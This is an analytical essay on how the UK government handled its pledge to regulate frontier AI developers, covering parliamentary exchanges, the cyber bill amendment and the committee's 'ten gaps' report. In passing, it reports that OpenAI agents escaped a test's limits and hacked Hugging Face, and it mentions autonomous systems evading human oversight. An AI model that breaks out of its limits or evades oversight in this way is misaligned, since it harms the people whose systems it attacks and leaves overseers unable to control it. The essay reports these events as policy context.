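Liz Kendall, the science and technology secretary, gave evidence to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 3 December. Two MPs described her evidence in a debate on AI safety a week later (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Chi Onwurah, the committee's Labour chair, said Kendall had promised to legislate against AI threats "where there is a legislative need" but had not committed to an AI bill. Ben Spencer, speaking for the Conservatives, said Kendall had suggested there would be "no generally applicable AI legislation in this Parliament".

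Spencer had an interest in making the government look inconsistent, and even his account does not show that Kendall had abandoned the manifesto pledge. Labour never promised a generally applicable AI law, so Kendall could have ruled one out and still legislated for the handful of frontier developers. Onwurah's account is more damaging because she was sympathetic to the government and still did not get a commitment to any bill.

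Narayan replied for the government in that debate, on 10 December. Victoria Collins, a Liberal Democrat, asked him when the AI bill would come to Parliament. Repeating Lloyd almost word for word, he said that the government did not speculate on legislation and would keep Parliament updated on the timing of "any consultation".

He also said that the "vast majority" of AI should be regulated at the point of use, the approach Clark had described in the summer. That left room for an exception for frontier models, but he did not say the government planned one. He did mention a new offence covering AI models optimised to produce child sexual abuse material, so ministers were willing to legislate about models themselves, at least where the model's purpose was criminal.

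The year then ended without a consultation. No minister seems to have told Parliament that the government had missed its deadline, and on 19 January 2026 Narayan again answered that the government did not speculate on future legislation. A consultation is unlikely to have come out unnoticed, because *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing published in October 2026, mentions none in its summary of what became of the pledge. The summary covers only the manifesto, the 2024 King's Speech and the fact that the government "has not introduced legislation on this topic".

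### A new session and some other bills

The next session of Parliament opened in May 2026. A year earlier, sources had told the Guardian that the comprehensive bill might become possible in that session. The King's Speech does not appear to have named an AI bill. Rough traced the government's commitment to the 2024 speech alone.

Peers challenged ministers on the subject in January and returned to it on 4 June and 16 July. In the June debate, one peer complained that ministers were legislating on cyber security but "have hesitated on a comparable approach to AI safety", according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026). The speaker blamed the hesitation on fear of harming growth, and said that the Pope, the head of MI5 and the founders of Anthropic were by then all calling for action.

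The session did include a Regulating for Growth Bill, but that bill is about making regulation more helpful to the economy, whereas Labour had pledged to add duties for a few AI developers. The bill is closer to the "AI growth lab" that Lloyd and Narayan had promoted in late 2025, in which regulators would relax particular rules so that companies could try out new AI products under supervision. About five months into the session, Rough wrote that the government had introduced nothing on the pledge.

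The Crime and Policing Act 2026 comes a little closer to the promised bill. Rough explained that it lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly on harms from illegal AI-generated content. Ministers can therefore write detailed rules later without another Act of Parliament. They had not used this power by October, and it mainly covers what AI systems produce. AI agents that hack companies or escape their developers' control are a different problem, which came to dominate the debate that summer.

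### What Starmer's ministers may have been planning

On 18 September 2026 the Guardian reported that ministers under Keir Starmer had begun work on compulsory testing of AI models before release, but that the work had since lapsed. When an MP asked Clark about such testing in July 2025, she said only that legislation would come.

If the Guardian was right, the government came closer to keeping its pledge in 2026 than its answers in Parliament suggested. For a time, it would have been working on the bill while telling MPs that "we do not speculate on legislation". That is a legitimate use of the phrase, but it left MPs unable to tell whether ministers were still working on the plan or had dropped it.

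By then Andy Burnham had replaced Starmer, and in July his government had abolished DSIT, the department that had promised the consultation. Science and innovation went to an enlarged business department under Jonathan Reynolds. Narayan became minister for AI, with posts in that department and the Cabinet Office, and he now attended cabinet, which Clark never had. The changes gave AI stronger representation at the top of government but left no single department clearly responsible for the old promise.

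The question became more urgent after several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and, in July, hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 4 September, in a letter titled *AI safety and ARIA governance*, Onwurah asked Narayan whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient or whether he was considering "additional statutory requirements" (House of Commons, 2026).

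Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to the AI minister, Narayan, about AI regulation on 16 September 2026. Narayan (2026) replied a week later that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". He denied having sent cabinet colleagues a letter on AI regulation the week before, and referred Byrne to an article he had written for the Times. The range presumably includes the legislation Labour had promised voters in 2024, but Narayan did not commit to a bill.

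Ministers may not have been able to say more. On 8 October, Breese (2026) wrote in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree how far its rules should go and which risks they should address. Ministers could have put such questions to the public in the consultation they had promised by the end of 2025.

### Powers through the cyber bill

Narayan sounded firmer four days later. "We will legislate wherever necessary," he said at Imperial College London, adding that the government would not "look to law alone". His speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), compared the present with 1833, when Britain appointed its first four factory inspectors because earlier laws protecting child workers had achieved little without anyone to enforce them.

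The comparison with 1833, when Britain had the laws but lacked the inspectors, is awkward for the government. In 2026 Britain had AISI, with over a hundred technical experts, but no law for them to enforce against frontier developers. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), Narayan told the companies not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks. This was a request, and ignoring it would not have broken any frontier AI law.

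The new law Narayan had in mind was an expansion of the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The government said it would look at how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, and at the risk of autonomous systems evading human oversight. It tabled an amendment on 19 October. According to Telecompaper, the amendment was meant to help the government understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring.

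Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, thought it went much further. On her reading, the government would be able to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require developers to test their models, and sanction those that refused. The bill covers essential services, so a developer could fall under it as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company relied on its model.

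Smith was writing an opinion piece against the clause and may have described its widest possible use. But if she was roughly right, the clause is the closest the government has come to binding the companies Labour had in mind. It would still be an odd way to keep the promise, because a developer would come under the law based on who bought its model, regardless of what the model could do. A very dangerous model that no essential service used might not be covered. The clause also depends on later regulations, and ministers promised to consult industry only after it had gone into the bill, whereas Kyle had promised to consult the public first.

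Smith also complained that the government had introduced the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, leaving Parliament perhaps one day to examine it. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments to the bill on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The bill had not become law by the end of the month.

### The committee's ten gaps

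*Guardrails for growth*, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's report of 18 November, identified ten gaps in the country's defences. Nobody had defined which harms and risks were acceptable. The state had no legal right of access to models, no power to stop a company from deploying one, and no guarantee of being told about serious incidents. Developers did not have to prove that a model was safe before release or let independent experts check their claims.

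The other four gaps concerned controls on models that companies use internally before release, the irreversible release of models that anyone can download, compensation for people harmed, and protection for whistleblowers. Kyle's short bill of 2024 would probably have covered access for testing and perhaps some of the evidence before release, but not most of the list. The range of issues a serious bill would need to cover had therefore grown a lot while the government delayed.

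The committee thought five approaches might be necessary together:

- targeted laws and regulations against known risks
- a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm
- a framework of digital rights, with remedies for people whose rights a system infringes
- criminal penalties for misusing models to cause harm
- international cooperation, including a convention on AI safety

It also asked the government to publish a strategy explaining how existing, proposed and new laws would fit together.

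The duty to prevent harm is the most interesting of these because it partly answers the objection that any law would soon be out of date. A law that lists particular tests becomes outdated as the technology changes, but a general duty leaves developers to work out what safety requires and holds them responsible if they do too little. The drawback is uncertainty, because a regulator or court would have to decide how much prevention was enough for systems that even their makers do not fully understand.

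Governments normally take up to two months to reply to a select committee, so a formal response was not due until January 2027. But Burnham gave an early indication of his response on 30 November, when Byrne questioned him at a hearing of senior MPs. In the transcript Byrne (2026) published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, the prime minister said AISI had written to him the day before to warn that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them.

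Burnham proposed four principles. Humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should check how well the companies manage those risks, possibly from inside their laboratories. Policy should aim to get the most benefit from AI while eliminating its dangers.

Byrne said these proposals echoed his committee's report, and two of them do closely match gaps it identified. A British law requiring incident reporting and independent checks would have gone a good way towards meeting the manifesto pledge. Burnham instead offered the proposals as the start of a conversation about "global guardrails", which Britain would lead during its 2027 G20 presidency. He said he had spoken to the leading companies, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry thought intervention was needed.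 Byrne was less sure that the companies would cooperate, and pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's report.

### Reynolds, Byrne and the fear of losing access

Reynolds moved further away from legislating on 6 December, when he told the BBC's *Sunday with Laura Kuenssberg* that he rejected a new law to slow or regulate frontier AI and that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty. He feared a situation in which Britain took a legal step "and as a result of that, lost access to the frontier models" (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). He thought having rules with nobody to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules.

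Kyle told MPs that nobody could go on television and defend a voluntary code. Two years later, Reynolds argued on television against making the tests compulsory. In the same week, the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, had called for testing before release to become the norm.

One of Reynolds's two arguments was that no single country could pass such a law, and that it is "not as easy" as passing one and watching the risks disappear, as Corbett also reported. This is true of slowing AI down, since American and Chinese companies would carry on at home whatever Westminster did. But Labour had promised the smaller step of binding developers, which the EU had already done for models sold in its market. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the cyber bill. If Smith read the amendment correctly, Reynolds's own government had asked Parliament seven weeks earlier for power to make foreign developers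 test their models.

His other argument, about access, is better. Smith cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11 per cent in the EU. Europeans therefore get somewhat less than the British, but the gap is only four percentage points, and some of those releases were only delayed. Britain had no frontier AI law, so such a law cannot explain its 7 per cent. Other rules, such as those on data protection, may explain part of both figures.

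According to a Guardian report relayed by Constantin, officials had a narrower fear that AISI could lose its early access to American tools if Britain created a new regulator. These numbers cannot confirm or rule that out. The companies give this access voluntarily, so they could end it without losing any British customers. The access is also valuable, since AISI had found that two OpenAI tools could break its hardest hacking test in five hours. A legal right to test models would protect AISI if the companies changed their minds, provided they obeyed the law.

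Byrne replied that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Countries routinely require imported cars and medicines to meet local standards. His point refutes the claim that one country cannot legislate, but it does not show that the companies would stay, since they could decline to sell in Britain.

Whether companies would leave depends mostly on what the law required of them. Kyle's short bill would have held them to promises they had already made, and few would probably give up the British market to avoid that. A law that filled all ten gaps the committee identified, with a power to halt deployment and liability for harm, would be a much bigger test of Reynolds's fear.
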